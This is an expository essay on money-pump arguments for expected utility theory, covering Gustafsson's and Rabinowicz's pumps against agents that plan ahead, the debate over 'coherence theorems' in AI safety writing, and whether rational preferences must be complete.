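# From Money Pumps to Expected Utility and Bayesian Updating

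## The basic money pump and what it leaves unproved

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than if it had refused them all, even though it follows its own preferences in accepting each one. An agent is anything that chooses between options based on its preferences, whether a person, a firm or a machine. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since at least the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational, whatever the preferences are about.

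Many of these arguments are meant to justify expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On that account, a rational agent acts as if it had assigned a number to each outcome and a probability to each possibility, and it chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The simplest money pump supports only a small part of this theory, the ban on preferences that run in a circle.

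### One penny for the same slice

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates the money pump with pizza. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. Just before the pineapple slice arrives, the diner accepts a free switch to onion, and then a free switch from onion to mushroom. The diner ends up with the mushroom slice they would have had anyway and has lost a penny.

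Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Someone who refused every offer would have ended up with the same slice and kept the penny.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which every trade costs money. A job candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each switch. After three switches the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer, and nothing in the candidate's preferences prevents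 another round.

Cyclic preferences like these need not come from confusion. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in such cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

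Circular preferences alone don't guarantee the loss. The diner must prefer pineapple to mushroom strongly enough to pay a penny for it. Yudkowsky replies that if the diner doesn't, we can imagine a stronger preference. Gustafsson adds a premise that if an agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers some souring of X to Y. A souring of X is certainly worse than X in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The diner must also care about the penny, or about a substitute such as the time spent moving slices around. The diner's tastes must stay fixed during the trades, and the diner must treat each offer as if it were the last. A diner who foresaw the whole series could stop partway, so Gustafsson finds this form of the pump unconvincing and rebuilds it with a different arrangement of offers.

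Even if all of that holds, the diner's loss of a penny does not by itself show that the preferences are irrational. Gustafsson uses two principles to reach that conclusion. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation, including those where nobody tries to exploit the agent. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the circumstances one is likely to meet can accept that the pump's trades lose money and still reject the second principle. Gustafsson does not claim that circular preferences are likely to harm anyone.

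### How little this establishes

The conclusion is that an agent's strict preferences should not form a cycle. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and so on down to some last option, it should not prefer that last option to A. The pump does not show which preference in a cycle the agent should change. Yudkowsky notes that three toppings can be put in strict order in six ways (thirteen, if ties count), and that a diner with any of these orderings is safe from the pump.

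Banning cycles of strict preference also doesn't guarantee that preferences are transitive. Suppose the diner prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but is indifferent between onion and mushroom. This ranking contains no cycle of strict preference, yet it is not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a pump for such cases. An agent holds A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. It swaps A for B and B for C, then pays to get back to A. This pump needs the extra premise that the agent will trade whenever the new thing is at least as good as the old, but an indifferent agent has no reason either to make a swap or to refuse it.

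Suppose a diner now ranks onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and onion above mushroom. The basic money pump argument doesn't constrain these preferences any further. The diner may still be unable to rank another topping, such as anchovy, against pineapple. The ranking also doesn't determine how many mushroom slices would make up for losing one onion slice, or whether the diner should choose pineapple for certain over a coin flip between onion and mushroom. If the diner has to guess which topping the kitchen has run out of, nothing so far requires the guesses to behave like probabilities or determines how they should change when the cook provides new information.

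### Utility, and the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Closing those gaps requires precise definitions. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome.

The basic relation between prospects is weak preference, from which the others are defined. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y but does not find Y at least as good as X. It is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other. It has a preferential gap if it finds neither at least as good as the other, as the diner does with anchovy. "Prefers" alone means "strictly prefers".

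A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the agent can compare every pair and, whenever it finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. But these numbers may record only the order of the outcomes, in which case their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two even-chance gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the ranking just as well, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and it now looks better.

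Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more informative numbers by asking about lotteries. Give mushroom the number 0 and onion the number 1. Then find the chance of onion, with mushroom as the alternative, at which the diner is indifferent between the gamble and a sure slice of pineapple. If that chance is 3/4, pineapple gets 0.75. The gamble's expected utility, the sum over its possible outcomes of probability times utility, matches:

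EU = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75

The starting point and the unit are arbitrary. Numbering the toppings 1, 4 and 5 would serve equally well, because pineapple still sits three quarters of the way up. (Temperature works the same way in Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

This procedure tacitly assumes that the diner values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. One of these conditions concerns mixtures, in which the agent plays one of two lotteries, chosen at random. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives an example with three outcomes. A 60% chance of playing a lottery with chances 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and a 40% chance of playing one with chances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, amount to a single lottery with chances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

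The four axioms, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
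- Independence: X is at least as good as Y exactly when X mixed with any third lottery is at least as good as Y mixed with that lottery in the same proportion.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Li wrote a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one axiom.

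The theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it provides no reason to assign probabilities where none have been supplied. It also isn't about losing money. The pizza trades are relevant to only part of one of its four axioms, Transitivity.

### The quarrel over "coherence theorems"

People often say that "coherence theorems" supply the missing steps between the pizza trades and expected utility. The phrase covers at least three kinds of result, which prove different things.

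Representation theorems are of the kind just described. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives their general form: behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalises it. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is another example. As *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains, Savage started from lotteries whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, with no probabilities attached, and recovered both a utility function and probabilities from the agent's preferences. These theorems do not cover agents that break an axiom, and they do not show whether breaking one harms the agent.

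Exploitation arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms harms the agent. Gustafsson's book gives money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but Gustafsson concedes that the argument for Continuity is only almost a money pump. These arguments need premises about how a rational agent plans and what counts as a defect, like the two principles used to infer from a lost penny that the diner was irrational. A reader can reject such premises without making a mathematical mistake. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote that describes the essay's demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

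Theorems about undominated behaviour assume that an agent avoids loss and conclude that its behaviour has a certain mathematical form. The best known is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The version in *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, assumes a set of possible worlds, a utility function on outcomes, and an agent whose observations rule some worlds out. Every undominated strategy for acting on those observations then looks like the strategy of someone who began with probabilities for the worlds and updated them by Bayes's rule. Because the theorem assumes a utility function, it cannot be the reason for having one.

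The boundaries between these kinds of theorem are not sharp. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is immune to sure loss from bets exactly when it obeys the laws of probability. Andrews rightly counts this as a representation theorem, in which "no sure loss" is the axiom. It is also a theorem about undominated behaviour, though it constrains beliefs, not preferences between outcomes.

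In 2023 Elliott Thornley and Dan Hendrycks criticised writers on AI safety for conflating representation theorems with exploitation arguments. Those writers often claimed that known theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and they used this claim to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Thornley and Hendrycks examined the theorems usually cited and found none that establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's make no reference to dominated strategies. Wald's does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments might support the claim instead, but it would then be only as well supported as their premises.

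Defenders of the name "coherence theorems" reply that it has always referred to a family of results. The Arbital entry defines them as results according to which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else some penalty follows. Under this definition, the kind of consistency and the penalty can vary between theorems. The defenders add that every theorem has premises and that nobody lists them all in a one-line summary.

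It is also easy to prove a small theorem where an agent that violates it loses money. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, negative where it would want payment, and no chain of swaps that returns to its starting point has a positive total price. If the agent would pay 3 cents to swap A for B and 2 cents to swap B for C, it must demand at least 5 cents to swap C for A, since otherwise the round trip would cost it money. This result does follow from ruling out money pumps, but it also assumes a price for every pair, which amounts to assuming Completeness, and it falls well short of expected utility.

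The complaint is right that no single theorem proves the sweeping claim in Yudkowsky's essay that anyone whose behaviour does not fit expected utility theory must be visibly harming themselves. The reply is right that, once the premises are written out, there are theorems that derive some kind of consistency from the absence of loss. The two sides largely agree about what each theorem contains, but they disagree about whether the premises, especially Completeness, should be taken for granted.

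The extensions of the basic pump go after its gaps one at a time:

- Rearranged offers are for agents that foresee the whole series of trades and would walk away from the simple version.
- Pumps with soured options are for pairs that an agent does not rank, where Completeness is at stake.
- Trades in several goods at once, such as Yudkowsky's apples and oranges, are for the step from a ranking to consistent rates of exchange.
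- Pumps with chance events in the middle are for Independence, when the agent knows the probabilities.
- Dutch books, sets of bets that together lose money however things turn out, are for deriving probabilities when nobody has supplied any.
- The complete class theorem is for whole policies that tie actions to evidence.
- Conditional bets, which stand only if some stated condition holds, are for the rule by which beliefs should change as evidence comes in.

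## Money pumps against an agent that plans ahead

The job candidate who paid a corrupt dean $60 to get back the original offer treated each switch as if it were the last. A candidate who knew in advance every switch the dean would offer could do better. Many philosophers concluded that money pumps work only against the short-sighted, and so are no argument against circular preferences.

Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. A pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows every offer beforehand. Some pumps work even against an agent with this knowledge.

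### Why foresight stops the basic pump

Call the full professorship A, the associate professorship B and the assistant professorship C. The candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To keep things simple, suppose the dean charges only once, $20 for the last switch. A-minus is the full professorship less $20. The candidate still prefers A-minus to B, and prefers C to A-minus. The candidate starts with A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

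1. C in exchange for A.
2. B in exchange for C.
3. A-minus in exchange for B.

A refusal at any point ends the dealing.

A *myopic* agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one. It accepts all three offers and ends up with A-minus, having paid $20 for a contract it could have kept for free.

A *naive* agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and sets out towards it without asking whether it will later change course. Circular preferences make picking difficult, because for each option there is another that the candidate prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a rule that forbids an option only if the agent prefers some available alternative both to that option and to everything the agent likes less than that option. This rules out A-minus, because the candidate prefers A both to A-minus and to B, the only option the candidate likes less than A-minus. The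 rule permits A, B and C, so a naive candidate may set out for B and accept two switches. At the third offer only B and A-minus are left, and the candidate pays the $20 because they prefer A-minus to B.

A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction. It predicts its last choices first and works back to the present:

- At the third offer, the candidate would choose A-minus over B.
- At the second offer, accepting therefore leads to A-minus and refusing leaves C. The candidate prefers C, so it would refuse.
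- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C and refusing leaves A. The candidate prefers C, so it accepts.

The candidate makes one free switch, stops at C and never pays for A. Rabinowicz also considers an agent that prefers the paid-for version of A to the result of the first switch. This agent foresees that accepting the first offer would lead it to pay to get A back, so it refuses and keeps A. In this kind of pump, a sophisticated agent never finishes with something it likes less than what it started with, because it correctly predicts where accepting the first offer will lead and can always refuse.

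The prediction about the third offer compared only A-minus and B. It ignored that the candidate once had A and could have kept it. This applies decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a decision point depends only on what can still be reached from it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the principle amounts to assuming agents without memory. That is an overstatement, because the agent may remember everything but can't treat an option that is gone as a reason for choosing between those that remain. But an agent that could rationally hold itself to a plan made at the start could avoid every pump described here.

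### Repeating the refused offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight defeats the pump. In the autumn of 1997 he noticed that this defence works only because a refusal ends the dealing. Suppose instead that the dean is persistent and repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to a total of three offers. The switches come in the same order as before, so the candidate ends up with A after accepting none, C after one, B after two and A-minus after three.

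At the last offer, the candidate accepts whatever the dean proposes, since it prefers what it would switch to and no more offers will follow. At the second offer, if the candidate accepted the first, it will end up with A-minus by accepting again and B by refusing, so it accepts. If it refused the first, it will end up with B by accepting and C by refusing, so it also accepts. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so the candidate accepts, makes all three switches and pays. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of options in the cycle and any number of offers, provided that the accumulating payments never reverse a preference.

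The weak point is backward induction. To solve the tree, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing the first offer, which is irrational according to the solution. It is unclear why an agent that has just chosen irrationally should trust itself to choose rationally from then on. Rabinowicz suggested that in a short tree the agent could treat such a choice as an isolated mistake, but irrational choices might also become a habit.

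*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how this doubt can block a money pump. Suppose the candidate expects to make a mistake later and finish with C if it accepts the first offer, but to finish with B if it refuses. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the candidate predicts mistakes only after that irrational move. These expectations are consistent with each other, and an agent that has them isn't pumped.

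### The Upfront Money Pump

In 2001 Rabinowicz described a tree that avoids this difficulty, but the agent in it only misses out on a bonus. He still thought that actually taking the agent's money required the more doubtful kind of tree. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed otherwise by replacing the bonus at the end of the 2001 tree with a payment at the beginning.

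The candidate again starts with A. This time accepting any offer ends the dealing, and refusing brings the next offer:

1. Pay $20 to keep A and be left alone (A-minus).
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

The candidate reasons backward from the third offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. So at the first offer it is choosing between A-minus now and B later. It prefers A-minus to B, so it pays the $20, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

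Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a tree like this BI-terminating, because every move that backward induction recommends ends the dealing. Such trees require only the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at decision points it can reach without an irrational choice.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the candidate could rationally refuse the first offer. It would then face the second offer still rational and still trusting itself to choose rationally. If it could rationally refuse that offer too, it would expect to choose rationally at the third and get C. But it prefers B, which it could get by accepting the second offer, so refusing the second offer is irrational. It would therefore take B at the second offer, and it can predict this at the first. Since it prefers A-minus to B, refusing the first offer is also irrational.

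Gustafsson and Rabinowicz try the same proof on the pump with repeated offers and find that it fails. If refusing the first offer is rational, they can show that the candidate would finish with B. To get a contradiction, they would also have to show that accepting leads to A-minus. But accepting might be irrational, and the weaker assumption doesn't cover what an agent does after an irrational move.

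The payment need not be small. Suppose the agent always prefers each option in the cycle to the next, even if it costs a cent more and no matter how much both already cost. An exploiter could begin by offering A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent. By the same backward reasoning, applied to about a hundred million offers, the agent accepts the first offer and pays the million. For most people, the assumption would fail at much lower prices. Longer cycles only require more offers. The exploiter first asks for a payment to keep the starting option, then offers each of the others in order of preference.

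The idea that foresight defeats money pumps has persisted despite these results. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) cites works by Sergio Tenenbaum (2020) and Johann Frick (2022) as evidence that the refutation has not caught on.

### One pump for every kind of agent

The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work against short-sighted candidates. A myopic candidate refuses to pay $20 for the contract it already has, refuses to exchange A for B, and then accepts C for free. A naive candidate doesn't aim for A-minus, so it refuses the only offer that costs money.

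A minimally sophisticated agent uses backward induction but need not trust itself to choose rationally after an irrational move. The Upfront Money Pump requires no more self-trust than that. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025) adds, as its title indicates, a single pump for all three kinds of agent. An exploiter with such a pump wouldn't need to know how the agent deliberates, and the agent couldn't escape by being short-sighted in one decision tree and far-sighted in another.

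### Ways to resist the Upfront Money Pump

One objection is that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying, because it can't make its later self refuse B and C and so can't keep A for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying makes sense given the candidate's preferences. But the argument is against those preferences, which are the reason the candidate can't keep A for free.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule called self-regulation, which roughly requires an agent to avoid, where it can, any move that might lead by permitted steps to a result it would not have picked from all the possible results. The candidate wouldn't have picked A-minus, so under this rule it refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that this refusal is irrational. He also gives a money pump that self-regulation doesn't block.

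Suppose a lottery will assign the candidate contract A, B or C with equal probability. The dean offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer to switch A for C, B for A, or C for B for $40. The candidate would accept any of these switches if its preferences were strong enough to outweigh the fee. Refusing therefore gives it an equal chance of each contract at a cost of $40, while paying now gives it the same chances for $20. The candidate pays $20 for a draw it could have had for free. Self-regulation doesn't help, because the candidate would not have chosen either of these fee-paying options.

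Others have tried to build money pumps that don't rely on backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss a pump by Tom Dougherty in which the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and each trade is worth making whatever the agent does about the other trades. That pump works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preference for an extra unit doesn't depend on how many it already has. In a pump by John Cantwell, the agent always ends up paying for something it could have had for free, but that isn't necessarily what it started with. The agent may even finish better off than it started, so the pump is a poor way to exploit it.

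Rabinowicz himself accepted that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but doubted that this makes the preferences irrational. In his 2000 paper, he compares them with the beliefs of someone who has good reason to expect to be brainwashed. A bookmaker who knows this person's current and future odds can arrange a series of bets on which the person is certain to lose, but the person's present distrust of their future opinions is well founded. Perhaps cyclic preferences can be well founded too, when the options differ in several respects. The Upfront Money Pump makes exploitation much harder to avoid, but it doesn't resolve this doubt, because the step from exploitation to irrationality still depends on the two principles that Gustafsson adds.

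### From cycles to transitivity

The pumps so far rule out only cycles of strict preference, but preferences can be intransitive without such a cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker now cares only about taste. The drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one.

The Upfront Money Pump fails here because it works only if the agent strictly prefers the last offer. Let A be three lumps, B one lump and C two lumps. At the last offer, the drinker is indifferent between A and C and may end up with either. Both are at least as good as B, and A is better, so the drinker refuses B at the second offer. The drinker then has no reason to pay at the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives two ways to turn such preferences into a strict cycle, which makes them exploitable.

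**Souring.** The first method uses small charges to break the ties. It needs the premise that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers X to any souring of Y. Suppose the drinker would still pay up to 3 cents to have three lumps instead of one. Then:

- Three lumps for 2 cents is better than one lump for free, because the drinker can taste the difference and thinks it worth the money.
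- One lump for free is better than two lumps for 1 cent, because they taste the same.
- Two lumps for 1 cent is better than three lumps for 2 cents, for the same reason.

This is a strict cycle. Suppose the drinker has agreed to buy three lumps for 2 cents. The seller first offers to end the dealing for one more cent, then offers one lump for free, then two lumps for 1 cent. If the drinker still prefers three lumps for 3 cents to one lump for free, the drinker pays the extra cent at once.

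The premise is itself a special case of transitivity. It takes us from "X is as good as Y" and "Y is better than soured Y" to "X is better than soured Y". But someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Using the premise against this traveller assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

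Gustafsson grants this and gives a different answer. He argues that indifference that persists despite a one-dollar charge behaves like a preferential gap, so a variant of his pump against gaps should work against it. This answer succeeds only if his argument for Completeness does.

**Eventwise dominance.** The second method uses gambles. It requires a different premise: if one gamble turns out at least as well as another in every event, and better in some event with a positive probability, the agent prefers the first gamble. Let the roll of a die decide which cup the drinker gets:

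| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The drinker prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. On a 1 or 2, Gamble 1 gives three lumps and Gamble 2 gives one, which the drinker likes less. On any other roll, the drinker is indifferent between the two cups. In the same way, the drinker prefers Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 because of what happens on a 5 or 6, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1 because of what happens on a 3 or 4. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on the gambles.

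The coffee drinker and the traveller can both accept dominance, so it doesn't assume transitivity in the way the souring premise does. But with a fair die, all three gambles give the same chance of each cup, so a drinker who cares only about those chances must be indifferent between the gambles. That drinker has to give up either dominance or the original preferences before anyone offers a trade.

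*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) accepts dominance but raises two problems with applying it in Gustafsson's 2010 version of the argument. One is that the agent's own probabilities are the ones that matter. If the drinker is convinced that the die can't land on 1 or 2, Gamble 1 loses its advantage over Gamble 2 and the strict cycle disappears.

The more serious problem is that preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year. The climber will find all three equally dull if in excellent condition by then, and equally horrendous if in mediocre condition. The climber has the non-transitive preferences only if in fair condition. Gambles that depend on the climber's condition produce one strict preference, which isn't enough for a cycle. Basing the gambles on a coloured wheel instead doesn't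 remove the uncertainty about the climber's condition. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but doesn't cover every case.

Gustafsson could reply that the argument needs only some possible situation in which the preferences lead to exploitation. A climber who already knew that next year's condition would be fair could face the coloured wheel and still have the non-transitive preferences. The reply fails if the climber's stated preferences were averages over all three conditions, a reading that Mongin also considers.

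Both methods work for any loop of options in which the agent finds each at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. This result doesn't require Completeness, but establishing full transitivity does, because without it an agent could find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but be unable to rank A against C.

### The premises so far

The case against strict cycles keeps the premises of the basic pump: fixed preferences, each strong enough to survive a small charge, and Gustafsson's two principles for getting from a needless payment to irrationality. For an agent that plans ahead, it adds these:

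- The agent knows the whole tree in advance.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at decision points it can reach without an irrational choice.
- Decision-tree separability holds.
- The situation described by the pump is possible for the options in question.

The argument for transitivity adds Completeness and either the souring premise or eventwise dominance.

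## Must every pair of options be comparable?

Much of the overall argument depends on Completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps. The argument for full transitivity relied on it, and so do Gustafsson's arguments for Independence and Continuity. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences.

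*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who helped build utility theory and called this axiom "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. If it has to choose, it will pick one in either case, so a single choice won't reveal which attitude it has. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that we could take an agent that obeys expected utility theory and relabel all its ties as gaps without making it more exploitable, so the distinction needs some practical consequence.

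The usual test of whether an agent is indifferent between two options or can't compare them is to make one slightly better or worse. Thornley gives the example of two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is taken out of one pot, the agent prefers the other, so the agent was indifferent. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar, which would mean they weren't indifferent.

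Suppose a traveller has no preference between a free trip to Austin (A) and a free trip to Boston (B). The traveller prefers A to the same Austin trip when it costs $1 (A-minus), but has no preference between A-minus and B either. The gap in the traveller's preferences remains even after A is made slightly worse, or "soured".

Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap. If even the smallest charge would give the traveller a preference, he treats the pair as a tie. He also assumes that the insensitivity is symmetrical. If the traveller can't rank a slightly worse Austin trip against Boston, there is also a slightly worse Boston trip that they can't rank against Austin.

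The test can give the same result for a traveller whose preferences are complete but not transitive. A traveller who was indifferent between A and B, and also between A-minus and B, would prefer neither option in each pair, just like the traveller with gaps. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and may do so only if the preferences are complete.

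Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, a finite mind can have complete preferences without already holding an opinion about every possible pair of options, just as a calculator can work out a sum when needed without storing the sum of every pair of numbers.

### The simple pump only permits the loss

Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Austin and knows that an agent will make up to two offers:

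1. Exchange Austin for Boston.
2. Exchange Boston for Austin and pay $1.

If the traveller refuses the first offer, there is no second. Accepting the first offer doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer Austin to Boston. Accepting the second doesn't either, because they don't prefer Boston to Austin less $1. But if they accept both, they have paid $1 for a ticket they already had.

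But they need not accept both offers. They could refuse the first and keep Austin, or accept it, refuse the second and keep Boston. In the Upfront Money Pump, the job candidate's preferences required the payment, but here the preferences only permit it. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. It is also an unreliable way to make money, because the seller may end up only having swapped a Boston ticket for an Austin one.

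Still, a traveller who accepts both offers has knowingly paid for what they could have kept for free. If that is irrational, and there is nothing wrong with their preferences or beliefs, one of the two choices must have been a mistake. Gustafsson argues that it was the first, because the second can't have been a mistake. By the time of the second choice, the free trip to Austin is gone, and under decision-tree separability the traveller can't count it against the options that remain.

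He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later, so the first exchange is irrational even if the traveller goes on to keep Boston. So, as a general precaution, an agent that can have X now should not pass it up for a later choice between Y and a soured X unless it prefers Y to the soured X.

A cautious traveller therefore keeps the Austin ticket, and the simple pump fails. Gustafsson's next pump exploits the caution itself.

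### The Precaution Money Pump

The traveller again holds the Austin ticket. This time there are four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep Austin.
2. Pay $2 and keep Austin.
3. Exchange Austin for Boston.
4. Exchange Austin for Boston and pay $1.

A traveller who refuses all four keeps Austin for free. Assume that none of these charges is enough to settle the choice between the cities. The traveller reasons backward:

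- At the fourth offer, the choice is between Austin and Boston less $1. The traveller doesn't rank these, so they might choose either.
- At the third offer, accepting gives them Boston for free. Refusing might lead to Boston less $1, which is worse, and can't lead to anything they prefer to Boston. Precaution tells them to accept.
- At the second offer, accepting gives them Austin less $2, and refusing leads to Boston. They don't rank these, so they might choose either.
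- At the first offer, accepting gives them Austin less $1. Refusing might lead to Austin less $2, which is worse, or to Boston, which they don't prefer. Precaution tells them to accept.

So the traveller pays $1 at once for a trip they could have had for nothing, in effect to avoid the risk of choosing to pay $2 a moment later.

Backward induction doesn't settle what happens at the second offer, so this tree, unlike the Upfront Money Pump, isn't BI-terminating. Gustafsson uses a longer proof by contradiction to show that the argument still requires no more self-trust than that pump does.

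In addition to the premises of the earlier pumps, the argument needs these:

- Insensitivity to souring is symmetrical.
- It is irrational to give up an option and then choose a soured version of it.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

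The last three premises and separability together imply the rule of precaution, which is hard to accept when the agent knows what it will do. Suppose the traveller always settles unranked pairs by choosing the city whose name comes later in the alphabet. They know that if they swap Austin for Boston, they will stay with Boston, but the rule of precaution still forbids the swap. Gustafsson replies that he derives the rule without assuming anything about what the agent expects, so certainty changes nothing. To reject the rule, the traveller would have to say that breaking the alphabetical rule once they had Boston would be *irrational*, and this contradicts separability.

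That reply defends the derivation, but it also shows how demanding the rule is. The traveller has to guard against a loss that is entirely under their control and that they are sure they will not cause.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

Thornley's 2023 critique of "coherence theorems", posted with Hendrycks's help, argues that an agent can avoid all such pumps by adopting a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

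In the simple pump, a traveller who swaps Austin for Boston has turned down a free trip to Austin. Austin less $1 is worse than the free trip, so under the policy they refuse the second offer and keep Boston. Refusing doesn't leave them worse off by their own preferences, because they never preferred Austin less $1 to Boston.

The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. By the second offer, the traveller has refused to pay $1 for Austin, so they won't pay $2. By the fourth, they have turned down a free trip to Boston, so they won't accept Boston less $1. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a free trip to Austin or Boston. Free Austin is better than Austin less $1, and free Boston is no worse, so the traveller has no reason to pay $1 for Austin as a precaution.

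Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the whole tree and it uses backward induction. Suppose the policy barred the traveller from choosing Y because they had turned down X, which they prefer to Y, and left them only Z, which they like even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so everything still available is worse than X. A traveller who looked ahead would have seen this and taken X.

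Gustafsson replies to Thornley that even if the traveller remembers the free Austin ticket, nothing about the options they have once they hold Boston gives them a reason to refuse Austin less $1. It is not worse than Boston, the only alternative. Refusing it because of a ticket that is no longer available is a kind of resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects on general grounds. He also argues that immunity to money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent can get the same immunity by having complete preferences.

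If an agent can avoid the pumps either by completing its preferences or by adopting the policy, avoiding them is no reason to complete its preferences rather than adopt the policy.

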